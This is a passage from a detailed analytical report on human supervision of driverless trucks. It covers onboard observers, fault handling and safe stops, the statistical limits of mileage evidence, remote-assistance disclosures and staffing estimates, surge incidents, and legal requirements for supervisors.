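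Tesla mainly receives data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device deployed, while NHTSA finds that airbags deploy in only 18 percent of crashes reported to the police. Comparing Tesla's recorded crashes per mile with police statistics would therefore make its cars look safer than they are. Road type would also bias the comparison in Tesla's favour, because drivers use supervised automation heavily on highways, where crashes per mile are less frequent than on city streets. A fair comparison would need the miles driven with the system on and off, on the same kinds of road, with the same definition of a crash.

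### Level 3 cars

Very few people have had to respond to a Level 3 takeover request on public roads. Honda leased 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada, where it works only in highway traffic at up to 40 mph. BMW followed in Germany in 2024 with a system limited to 60 km/h (37 mph).

The market had shrunk by early 2026. Mercedes-Benz launched its updated S-Class in January without Drive Pilot, citing weak demand and high costs. China had approved two Level 3 models in December 2025, but for trials by designated fleet operators rather than for general sale. Most of these systems work at speeds well below highway truck speeds.

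No manufacturer appears to have published takeover data from its Level 3 customers, such as how many requests the cars issued, how long drivers took to respond, and how often the car had to stop because nobody responded. Without such data, a company planning to run Level 3 trucks at 65 miles per hour would have to set its time budget using results from simulators and test tracks.

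## Driverless trucks on public roads: who is still on board and why

Aurora, Bot Auto and Kodiak have each hauled commercial loads with no safety driver at the wheel. Many automated trucks still carry someone, and the reasons vary between operations. The table shows who was aboard, according to reports published between April and November 2026.

| Operation | Start | Who is aboard |
|---|---|---|
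| Kodiak, Permian Basin | December 2024 | Nobody |
| Aurora, PACCAR trucks | May 2025 | Observer in the driver's seat |
| Bot Auto, Houston to Dallas | April 2026 | No safety driver |
| Volvo, Dallas–Houston | May 2026 | A person, until driverless runs begin |
| Aurora, International trucks | July 2026 | Nobody in front; on some trips a roadside technician in the rear |
| Kodiak, Dallas–Laredo | September 2026 | Safety driver |

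### Aurora and PACCAR

Aurora completed its first driverless round trip between Dallas and Houston in late April 2025. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, rode in the rear seat and called the trip "pretty boring" on Aurora's website. On May 1, Aurora (2025) announced a regular service and reported that it had completed 1,200 driverless miles.

The trucks came from PACCAR, the maker of Peterbilt and Kenworth. Two weeks after the announcement, Urmson (2025) wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that PACCAR wanted a person in the driver's seat because its base vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora considered this unnecessary, citing 2.7 million tests, but agreed for the sake of the partnership. An observer who had been riding in the back on some trips moved to the front.

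Urmson does not identify the parts or say what the observer could do if one failed. Someone who never operates the truck cannot make up for a failed brake. PACCAR's request is easier to understand if it wanted a person who could step in, but Aurora insists that the observer has no such role. In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a spokesperson said that observers have no part in the decision to stop, but help get a truck moving again after it has pulled over, for instance because of rain, in which Aurora had not yet validated its trucks.

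Aurora expanded the service with observers aboard. It added night driving between Dallas and Houston (Aurora, *The Road Never Sleeps*), then a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso (FreightWaves, *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*).

On July 22, 2026, Aurora put trucks on the Dallas–Houston route with nobody in the front seats. It had bought the tractors from the manufacturer International and hired the engineering firm Roush to install redundant systems and Aurora's newer hardware. On some trips, a member of the roadside-assistance team may ride in the rear seat to gather feedback and help with breakdowns (Lockridge, 2026, *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*). Aurora says this person neither drives nor supervises the driving.

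Six days later, PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, said that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its autonomous trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). PACCAR and Aurora are planning a truck that PACCAR would build on its own assembly lines with Aurora's third-generation hardware, which is due to enter production in the second half of 2027. Morgan Stanley expects PACCAR to eventually approve operation without an observer, according to a research note quoted by FreightWaves.

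Whether an Aurora truck carries an observer therefore depends largely on who built the truck. PACCAR's concern is about its own parts, so the observer in a PACCAR cab does not show that Aurora's driving software needs help, and running International trucks without an observer does not resolve that concern. Aurora also had a commercial reason to remove the observer, because carriers, shippers and investors had told Morgan Stanley that they regarded an empty cab as the benchmark.

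Aurora's fleet remains small. Urmson counted 25 operating trucks in July, and only a handful of them were the new Internationals. Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production* reported that at the end of October the company still expected to have 200 trucks by the end of the year and to build 20 a week from early December. Two weeks later, finanzen.at's *Aurora* (2026) reported that late hardware deliveries and component quality checks had slowed assembly.

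### Volvo, Bot Auto and Kodiak

Volvo builds its autonomous trucks on its own production line, which avoids the retrofitting that Aurora's International trucks need. Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026) reports that Volvo began hauling commercial freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2026 for the logistics company DSV and in June for the technology firm AVI-SPL. The trucks are not yet driverless. Volvo plans to begin driverless operations in the first quarter of 2027, and Morgan Stanley expects it to approve running the trucks without an observer then.

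Bot Auto's founder, Xiaodi Hou, previously ran TuSimple, one of whose trucks struck a barrier on Interstate 10 in 2022. In late April 2026, Bot Auto delivered its first commercial load without a safety driver aboard, over 230 miles between Houston and Dallas. Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* mainly covers the trip's cost and does not mention remote support or whether anyone else was in the cab. One delivery shows that the truck could make the trip but gives almost no information about how often it would fail.

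Kodiak's trucks have run with empty cabs the longest. Its customers have operated them with nobody aboard in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico, since December 2024, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*. Industrial hauling is an easier place to start because oilfield trucks often use private or lightly traveled roads at lower speeds, and a truck that stops there is less likely to have traffic approaching at 70 miles per hour.

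Kodiak still relies on safety drivers on highways. One sits at the wheel on its 435-mile route between Dallas and Laredo. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that trucks on Interstate 45 are completing the run "without a safety observer taking control". This observer is also a safety driver, since they can take control. Kodiak plans to remove this observer by the end of 2026.

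Kodiak has made its launch conditional on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It publishes the percentage of the case's claims and evidence that are materially complete. Kodiak AI (2026) reported 93 percent in early September, and the figure had reached 96 percent by the end of the month. This percentage measures how much of the case is complete, not the probability that the truck is safe, and the remaining 4 percent could include the hardest items.

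### Inspection, fuel and breakdowns

A driverless truck still needs people to check its tires, brakes, lights and trailer coupling before it leaves, and to clean its sensors. One person at a terminal can do this for many trucks in a shift.

Fueling can also wait until the truck reaches a terminal if the route is short enough. At an assumed 7 miles per gallon, the 600-mile trip from Fort Worth to El Paso uses about 86 gallons, well within the capacity of a typical long-haul tractor. Longer routes may need a staffed fuel stop.

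If a tire bursts and nobody is aboard, Aurora sends a member of its team to the truck. A truck stopped halfway between Fort Worth and El Paso would be 300 miles from either end, more than four and a half hours' drive for a technician based at a terminal. If technicians were stationed every 100 miles along the route, none would have to drive more than 50. The distance helps explain why Aurora puts roadside staff in the rear seat on some of its longer routes, although each of those trucks then needs a paid person aboard. Lockridge reports that Aurora is arranging for companies that already repair conventional trucks to take on the roadside work.

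Police and firefighters also need someone to talk to. A driver can explain what is in the trailer, follow hand signals and move the truck when asked. Without a driver, emergency crews need a way to reach the company's support staff, and Texas requires operators to explain in a written plan how crews can do this, according to Financial Express. Remote assistants can also advise a truck at an unusual road closure. Some small tasks are still not automated. Aurora's trucks, for example, cannot sound their horns autonomously, Financial Express reports, citing the *Wall Street Journal*.

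### How a truck detects a fault and reaches a safe stop

Aurora says its launch trucks have redundant braking, steering, power, sensing, control, computing, cooling and communication systems. It does not explain in its launch announcement how a truck switches to a backup after a fault.

A monitoring computer constantly compares the steering angle it has commanded with the angle it measures. If the main steering motor fails at 65 miles per hour and the computer waits until the two angles have disagreed for 0.2 seconds before declaring a fault, the truck travels about 6 meters during that wait. The computer then shuts off the failed motor and a second motor takes over. A shorter wait would catch faults sooner but cause more false alarms.

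At this point the truck can still steer normally, but another failure could leave it without steering. The system therefore has to end the trip while the backup still works. How far it can safely travel depends on the fault:

- If a cooling pump fails, the computers may take several minutes to overheat, so the truck can probably leave at the next exit.
- If mud covers a long-range sensor, the truck has to slow down until it can stop within the distance that its other sensors cover.
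- If the main computer fails, a simpler backup may have only enough sensor data to guide the truck onto the shoulder.
- If the truck can no longer steer reliably, braking in its lane may be the safest remaining option.

A severe air leak can override this choice. On a heavy truck, strong springs apply the parking brakes when air pressure falls too low, so the truck may stop where it is, whatever the software commands.

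Once the truck has stopped, it switches on its warning lights and alerts the support staff. If it pulled over for a temporary reason, such as heavy rain, it may be able to continue after the rain has passed. Aurora says its trucks can resume a trip on their own when conditions allow. A burst tire or failed motor requires a technician, and the truck remains an obstacle until one arrives.

### Stopping on a shoulder or in a lane

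A truck on the shoulder is still close to traffic. Trailers are 8.5 feet wide and an interstate shoulder is typically about 10 feet wide, so a truck parked at the outer edge is about 18 inches from the right-hand lane. A driver who drifts slightly out of that lane could hit it.

Stopping in a lane is more dangerous, because every approaching driver has only seconds to notice the truck and brake or move over. A truck stopped in a live lane at night depends on those drivers' attention, as the stopped Honda in San Antonio did, even though nobody in the truck has to act within seconds.

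Truck drivers normally warn traffic by placing reflective triangles on the road. On a divided highway, the farthest triangle is about 200 feet behind the truck, which gives a driver approaching at 70 miles per hour about two extra seconds of warning. Since October 7, 2026, FMCSA has allowed operators of Level 4 trucks to use warning beacons on the cab instead, under a five-year exemption. The agency concluded that the beacons would probably be at least as safe as the existing devices.

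Drivers' and safety groups opposed the exemption. Land Line reports that the Truck Safety Coalition objected to experimenting on public roads with "such a scarcity of information". Cab-mounted beacons work as soon as the truck stops, and nobody has to walk along a highway to place them. However, a triangle, unlike a beacon, can be placed before a bend or the crest of a hill that hides the truck. Crash records from shoulder stops would help show which is safer, but no company appears to have published any.

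### What half a million miles can show

*Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes* (Phoenix Chamber, 2026), a reprinted company announcement, reports 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 and no collisions "attributed" to Aurora's system. That wording does not rule out collisions that Aurora blames on others. By October 8, the company had reported more than 500,000 driverless miles.

Suppose that there had been no crashes of any kind in 500,000 miles. The true crash rate could still be well above zero. If crashes occur at random at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

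*r* = ln 20 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If trucks drive 500,000 miles without a crash, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on their crash rate at 6 per million miles, or one crash every 167,000 miles. A single crash would raise the limit to about 9.5 per million.

Human drivers had about 0.01 fatal crashes per million miles in the 2015 figures that Endsley presented. Aurora's mileage is therefore only enough to rule out a fatal-crash rate more than about 570 times as high. The 2015 figures cover all vehicles, but even if the rate for heavy trucks were several times higher, the multiple would still be more than 100.

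The clean record is good news, but the mileage is also too low to show much about less serious crashes. At the rate of one crash per 491,641 miles in the same presentation, an average human driver would have about a 36 percent chance of covering 500,000 miles without a crash, so many ordinary drivers could match this record. The chance would be higher on highways, where crashes are less frequent.

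There is even less evidence for trucks with nobody in the front seats. FreightWaves reports that observers had ridden in all of Aurora's earlier driverless trucks, although Urmson mentioned them on only some of the first trips. Aurora had logged nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June 2026, before the International trucks entered service. It drove roughly 60,000 more by early October, some of them in PACCAR trucks with observers. Even if the front seats had been empty for all 60,000 miles and there had been no crashes, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 50 crashes per million miles, or one every 20,000 miles.

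If the observers on board never intervened, the earlier miles are as useful as later miles without observers for judging how well the system drives, but less useful for judging what happens after a truck stops, because an observer was there to help.

By the same formula, if Kodiak's trucks completed 100 consecutive 230-mile trips on Interstate 45 without anyone taking control, they could still need help as often as once every 7,700 miles.

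Larger fleets would produce evidence much faster. Two hundred trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year, would take nine and a half years to cover the 285 million miles without a fatal crash that are needed to show that they beat the 2015 human rate. The 30,000 trucks that Aurora hopes to have on the road by 2030 would take just over three weeks. By then, however, thousands of trucks would already be in service, and any major change to the software or hardware would weaken the case for counting earlier miles.

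### Safety cases and outside review

Because test driving cannot by itself provide enough evidence before launch, developers rely on safety cases. The top claim might be that a truck is acceptably safe between Dallas and Houston. Narrower claims support it, such as that the truck can reach the shoulder after losing a steering motor. Engineers back each of these with analysis, simulation and tests, such as disabling a motor on a track at different speeds and loads. Urmson says Aurora's tests cover nearly 10,000 requirements.

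A safety case applies only to the conditions it describes. Aurora has used the same framework to assess night driving, new routes and the International truck. The approach makes assumptions visible, so a reviewer can ask why engineers tested a fault at one speed but not another. Like fault tests on a track, it can miss unforeseen hazards. The developer also decides what counts as acceptably safe.

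Part of Aurora's evidence comes from simulated reconstructions of past fatal crashes on the Dallas–Houston route, described in *Preventing Fatal Collisions*. Aurora concludes that its system would have prevented all 29 crashes in which it could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the collision. The company also varied the vehicles' speeds and positions to test related situations. The result suggests that the system can avoid many errors that people make. However, crashes caused by human drivers cannot reveal new kinds of crash that automation might cause, and the result depends on how accurately the simulator represents Aurora's sensors and trucks.

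Edge Case, a safety firm, reviewed Aurora's safety case and, according to Aurora, found it "well-structured, substantively aligned with leading industry best practices, and actively maintained". This describes the quality and upkeep of the safety case, but it doesn't establish whether Edge Case repeated the tests or agreed that the remaining risk is acceptable. A full published review could show which claims Edge Case examined, what it questioned and how Aurora responded.

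Aurora had validated and approved the truck for driverless use, but PACCAR, which built it, still wanted someone in the driver's seat. Because the evidence behind Aurora's safety case is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether PACCAR was too cautious or Aurora was not cautious enough.

### Missing independent data

The main federal source of data is the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The reporting rules have been looser since June 2025, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). Companies must still report any covered crash of a vehicle with an automated driving system if a vehicle had to be towed away, according to a 2026 NHTSA filing. A truck that stops in a lane without being hit would not produce a crash report, even if other drivers had to swerve around it.

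The accuracy of the reports also depends on the companies that file them. *Government Questions Avride Crash Reports About Injuries*, from CarComplaints.com, describes an NHTSA inquiry into Avride, which operates driverless cars. Avride had reported no injuries in crashes where local police reports recorded injuries. The inquiry does not concern trucks, but it shows why regulators need to check company reports against other records.

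To judge driverless trucks, an independent analyst would need the miles driven with and without a person in a front seat, and every collision regardless of blame. The analyst would also need a record of every safe stop, including where the truck stopped, how long it stayed and whether anyone aboard or sent to the scene helped it leave. Safe stops happen far more often than fatal crashes, so these records could reveal a problem within thousands of miles.

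## Remote assistance: what operators disclose and how many trucks one person can support

The number of remote assistants a driverless fleet needs depends on how often its trucks ask for help, how long each request takes to answer, and how long a truck can reasonably wait. Developers publish little about these factors. The fullest public account comes from seven companies' replies to Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, who wrote to them on February 3, 2026. Of the seven, only Aurora runs heavy trucks; May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox work mainly on passenger vehicles. Markey did not write to the truck developers Kodiak and Bot Auto.

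### What Aurora told the senator

Aurora's remote assistants can advise a truck that contacts them but cannot drive it, and the truck must stay safe if nobody answers. Interiano writes that the assistants work in Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania, and that some used to drive Aurora's test trucks. The company records every session.

The assistants work 12-hour day or night shifts, with four days on and three off, then three on and four off. That averages 42 hours a week, so staffing one desk around the clock takes four employees.

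Shifts of that length are less of a concern because assistants handle separate requests rather than watch the road continuously, but they still need sound judgment overnight. Aurora trains them to manage fatigue, restricts personal devices, and tells them to leave their desks during breaks. May Mobility goes further and requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

Markey also asked how often vehicles request help and how many vehicles each assistant covers. Interiano answered only that the frequency "varies" and gave no staffing ratio.

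### How the seven companies compare

The table combines the letters with follow-up answers published in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and assistant, excluding the time the assistant needs to look at the scene and decide.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where assistants work | One-way delay | Staffing |
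|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | "Relatively small number" |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | Not given |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | No, but staff can prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad | About 70 on duty for more than 3,000 vehicles |
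| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey responded by asking NHTSA to investigate.

Waymo reasonably objected to publishing the number of requests. Its letter says a car can send a request while it keeps driving, and that it resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. A raw count would therefore overstate how much help the cars need. Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's plan. That figure would have avoided the problem, but Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

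Motional reported that about 90 percent of its remote sessions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6 percent. The drop suggests that its vehicles have become better at getting around obstacles, but it doesn't show that they ask for help less often, because the share would also fall if other kinds of requests had increased.

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a safety concern and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. A quarter-second delay matters a great deal to someone steering but adds little to an exchange that already takes several seconds. The greater risk for an assistant is that the scene changes while they are considering it. The companies respond that the vehicle checks any advice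 against what its sensors detect at the time.

### When advice is wrong or is not enough

That check has failed at least once. Markey's office describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. A vehicle can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist there, but it is less able to reject a wrong answer about a scene it could not interpret. If a truck requested help to determine whether a lane was open and the assistant misread the cones, the truck might find the lane physically clear and drive into a work zone.

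Advice may also be useless when someone needs a vehicle moved at once. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer in Austin had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way. Few officers could do the same with a tractor-trailer.

Tesla says it allows remote driving so that a car can be moved out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Once other measures have failed, its staff may take control of a car that is stopped or nearly stopped. Waymo has a narrower tool for a car that has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. Specially trained staff can prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says it has used this tool only in training.

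A similar tool could help a truck that stops in a live lane but can still move. Aurora has ruled out remote control altogether, so an intruder who broke into the link could not steer or brake the truck either. But such a truck may have to stay in the lane until a technician arrives.

### Why remote driving is harder at highway speed

A remote driver sees the road after a short delay, and each steering input takes more time to reach the truck. Motional does not drive its vehicles remotely, but it gives figures of 300 milliseconds for the video and 80 for the reply. With those delays, a truck at 65 mph would travel 11 meters (36 feet) before receiving a steering input, even if the driver reacted instantly. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, it would travel 1.7 meters.

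*Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2020) reviews experiments on the effect of delay. The last column of the table gives the distance traveled during each delay at 65 mph.

| Delay | Finding | Distance at 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, under 170 ms | Minimal effect on driving | Under 5 m |
| Constant, under 300 ms | Minimal effect in a second study, but worse driving above 300 ms | Under 9 m |
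| Constant, 500 ms | Driver kept a real vehicle in its lane on a closed track at 30 km/h (19 mph) | 15 m |
| Over 700 ms | Worse driving in two further studies | Over 20 m |

The track test results are less encouraging for trucks. The test vehicle's position in the lane had a standard deviation of 0.4 meters. A 2.6-meter-wide trailer centered in a 3.6-meter lane has half a meter to spare on each side. If a truck's position varied by the same amount around the center of the lane and followed a normal distribution, part of the truck would be over a line about a fifth of the time. The test speed was also less than a third of highway speed.

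Drivers can learn to allow for a constant delay by steering slightly early, but a varying delay is harder to anticipate. Goodall describes an experiment in which drivers made half as many errors when researchers held back the signal, replacing a varying delay that averaged 97 milliseconds with a constant one of 358. At 65 mph, though, a truck would travel another 7.6 meters during the added delay before it began to brake, and Goodall warns that this could be disastrous in a sudden emergency. Most of the experiments took place in simulators or controlled, low-risk settings, so the results may not carry over to traffic.

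A lost connection is more dangerous than a slow one. In 2018, Phantom Auto drove a vehicle from 600 kilometers away using two cellular networks at once, so that one could cover for the other. Other demonstrations have occasionally lost the signal, which Goodall describes as unacceptable. During a two-second loss at 65 mph, a truck would travel 58 meters with nobody steering. It would need enough automation to keep its lane and stop safely by itself, which is most of what a Level 4 truck must be able to do. Remote driving therefore cannot make up for a truck's inability to stop safely from highway speed on its own.

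The remote driver's view is limited too. Sending video takes an estimated 3 to 20 megabits per second, depending on how much of the surroundings it shows and in what detail. Even with good video, the driver cannot feel a swaying trailer pull on the truck. A remote driver who joins mid-trip also has to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. If that took 20 seconds, as it did for some people in the video study that Zhang cites, a truck at 65 mph would travel 580 meters in that time.

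### Starsky Robotics

Starsky Robotics, a San Francisco startup, built its business around remote driving. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, told Fortune (2017) that each driver would be able to monitor 10 to 30 trucks and occasionally control them. In a February 2017 test, one of its trucks hauled empty milk crates about 180 miles and drove itself roughly 85 percent of the way.

The Trucker reports that Starsky made a low-speed run along 7 miles of closed road in February 2018, then a run at 55 mph on a closed expressway in May 2019. On June 16, 2019, one of its trucks traveled 9.4 miles on Florida's Turnpike in normal traffic with nobody aboard. A driver in Jacksonville, about 200 miles away, steered it out of a rest area and onto the highway, and took over again after the exit. According to VentureBeat, he watched six live camera feeds and used a wheel like those made for video games.

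FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics tests first unmanned autonomous truck on public highway in Florida* reports that only about 0.2 miles of the trip were driven remotely. On the highway, the automated system drove and the person in Jacksonville ordered a lane change. The run is therefore evidence for low-speed remote driving at the ends of a trip, not for steering a truck remotely at 55 mph.

Seltz-Axmacher's ratio was plausible for a service of that kind. If a remote driver handles one mile at 15 mph at each end of a 200-mile highway trip, the remote driving takes 8 of about 226 minutes. One driver could then serve at most 28 trucks, and only if they arrived in perfect sequence. A driver who was busy half the time could serve 14. If the automation also relied on that driver to take over within seconds on the highway, each truck would need its own remote driver.

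Starsky never ran a fleet large enough to test the ratio. Its founder told Park, an editor at Heavy Duty Trucking, that the company closed in March 2020 after failing to raise more money. He still believed, as he told Transport Topics in *Starsky Robotics Founder Discusses Future of Autonomous Trucking*, that carriers could profitably combine existing driver-assistance technology with a remote driver.

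### How many assistants 200 trucks would need

Call centers have long used the Erlang C formula to decide how many people to put on duty, and Goodall applies it to remote operators. The example below uses assumed figures because no truck company has published the ones the formula requires. Suppose 200 trucks are on the road at 55 mph, each needs help once every 100 miles on average, and an assistant spends 3 minutes on each request.

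Together, the trucks cover 11,000 miles an hour and make 110 requests. One assistant can answer 20 an hour. The load, *a*, is 110 / 20 = 5.5, meaning that the requests keep five and a half people busy on average. With *m* assistants on duty, the chance that a truck has to wait is:

*P* = *B* / (*S* + *B*)

*B* = (*a*^*m* / *m*!) × *m* / (*m* − *a*)

*S* = 1 + *a* + *a*² / 2! + … + *a*^(*m* − 1) / (*m* − 1)!

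For 10 assistants, *B* is 15.5 and *S* is 231.5, so *P* = 15.5 / 247.0, or about 6 percent. Trucks that have to wait are delayed by an average of 1 / (20 × (*m* − *a*)) hours, or 40 seconds.

| Requests per truck | Assistants on duty | Trucks per assistant | Chance of waiting | Average wait, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per 100 miles | 6 | 33 | 78% | 6 min |
| One per 100 miles | 8 | 25 | 25% | 72 s |
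| One per 100 miles | 10 | 20 | 6% | 40 s |
| One per 100 miles | 12 | 17 | 1% | 28 s |
| One per 1,000 miles | 2 | 100 | 12% | 2 min |
| One per 1,000 miles | 3 | 67 | 2% | 73 s |

Six assistants could in principle keep up with a load of 5.5, but requests come at random, and queues that form in busy spells take a long time to clear. Each extra assistant shortens the waits by less than the one before. A company whose trucks wait safely on a wide shoulder might accept eight assistants, while one whose trucks tend to wait in traffic would want more than ten.

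If each truck in a fleet of 200 asks for help every 1,000 miles instead of every 100, the fleet needs 3 assistants instead of 10. Staffing falls less than the number of requests because one long call occupies a third of a three-person team. Twenty trucks that each ask every 100 miles produce the same load as 200 that ask every 1,000 miles, so they also need 3 assistants for a 2 percent chance of waiting, or about one assistant for every 7 trucks. A company with 25 trucks, as Aurora had in July 2026, could therefore have few trucks per assistant simply because it is small.

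The length of each request matters as much as the frequency. If each request took 6 minutes instead of 3, the fleet in the first example would need 17 assistants, or one for every 12 trucks, to keep the chance of waiting at about 7 percent.

These figures count only people at their desks. Under Aurora's rotation, keeping 10 assistants on duty at all hours takes 40 employees, before allowing for vacations or breaks. May Mobility's breaks, including lunch, leave about 84 percent of a shift for work, so keeping 10 desks occupied on that schedule would take 12 people on shift.

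Waymo's disclosure allows a rough comparison with a real service. It has about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty, though not all of them are on the road at once. At the same ratio, 200 trucks would need 5 assistants. Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, which is 340 miles for each hour an assistant is on duty. At that mileage per assistant, 200 trucks traveling at 55 mph would need 32 assistants, or one for about every 6 trucks. The estimates differ because a truck on a long trip covers far more miles in an hour than a robotaxi, which spends part of the day parked or in city traffic. City driving probably also produces more questions per mile, and Waymo's assistants do other jobs, such as checking whether a car is clean. A truck company therefore can't use either ratio to determine how many assistants to hire.

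Goodall used the same formula to estimate the staff needed if every vehicle in the United States were automated. If each vehicle made one request per 397 hours of driving and each request took 5 minutes, about 19,000 operators could cover the country. The request rate came from Waymo's 2018 records of how often its test cars left automated mode, which Goodall notes is not the same as how often a car would ask for help. In a pool of that size, random peaks in requests largely cancel out, and cutting the permitted failure rate from one in a hundred to one in a billion took only 6.3 percent more operators. In the 200-truck fleet, reducing the chance of waiting from 6 percent to 1 percent takes 20 percent more operators.

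### When every truck calls at once

The Erlang C formula assumes that trucks need help independently of one another. An ice storm, a closed interstate or a faulty map update could break that assumption by affecting every truck on a route at once.

If all 200 trucks need help at once, 10 assistants spending 3 minutes on each truck would take an hour to help them all, and the average truck would wait 28 minutes. A team of 3, which was adequate when each truck needed help every 1,000 miles, would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The company would need 60 assistants to clear the queue in 10 minutes.

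Goodall tested a surge by adding a million vehicles to the national fleet at the busiest hour of the night shift. More than half of requests then had to wait, but only for an average of about 8 seconds. The waits were short because the scenario assumes that each vehicle still requests help at its usual rate, which can jump in a real emergency.

This happened to Waymo in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a power outage hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

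Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a more detailed account. The outage began around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for remote assistance rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo says ordinary traffic caused some of these stops. In over 96 percent of them, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency crews had to retrieve it.

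The filing shows a weakness in the reassurance that companies gave Markey. Less than three weeks after the filing, Waymo stressed in its letter to him that its cars resolve most questions without waiting for an answer, but some had waited at the dark intersections. So a vehicle can fully control its own driving and still need an assistant's help to get out of the way.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also backed up. City officials told a hearing in March 2026 that they had called it 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The head of the city's emergency department said its responders ended up moving many of the cars, whereas Waymo knew of only two that they had moved. A truck company would also have police calling about stopped trucks while the trucks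 were sending requests for help.

Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University told Fortune (2025) that the incident was an "operational management failure", since Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and that Waymo should have suspended service sooner. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, takes robotaxis out of service or brings in more staff. A truck fleet could likewise hold trucks at their terminals when a storm approaches, though this would not help those already on the highway.

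Adding remote assistants may not help if the fault lies in the automated system or in the network that connects it. On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan and could not move. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Gioino (2026) reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. A truck carries no passengers, but if it stops on an elevated highway, it may have no shoulder to pull onto.

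When many vehicles need the same guidance, the operator can save time by giving it once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed in an analysis that some of the stalled Waymo cars were blocking one another, which is hard to sort out if assistants deal with each car separately. Waymo can now mark a whole area as having lost power, so that its cars there send fewer requests. In the truck example, a single instruction to leave a closed interstate at the same exit could replace 200 three-minute exchanges. An error in that instruction would also reach all 200 trucks, so a company would want a second person to check it first.

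## What the law requires of human supervisors

No federal rule in the United States sets the number of driverless trucks per remote assistant or the training an assistant needs, so each company decides how many assistants to employ and how to train them. By contrast, a person who drives a heavy truck between states needs a commercial license and a medical certificate, has to take drug and alcohol tests, and must keep to the hours-of-service limits. A supervisor's legal duties therefore depend largely on whether that person legally counts as a driver.

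| Rules | Person required | Main qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| US federal, Levels 2 and 3 | Driver behind the wheel | Commercial license, medical certificate |
| US federal, Level 4 | Nobody behind the wheel | None yet for remote assistants |
| Texas, Level 4 | Nobody | None; the company needs state authorization |
| California, first stage of testing | Safety driver | Commercial license |
| Germany, Level 4 | Technical supervisor, who can be remote | Technical training, driving license |
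| UN Regulation No. 157, Level 3 | Driver in the seat | Driving license |
| China, Level 4 freight | Safety officer on board, in principle | Professional transport qualification |

### Federal rules and an empty cab

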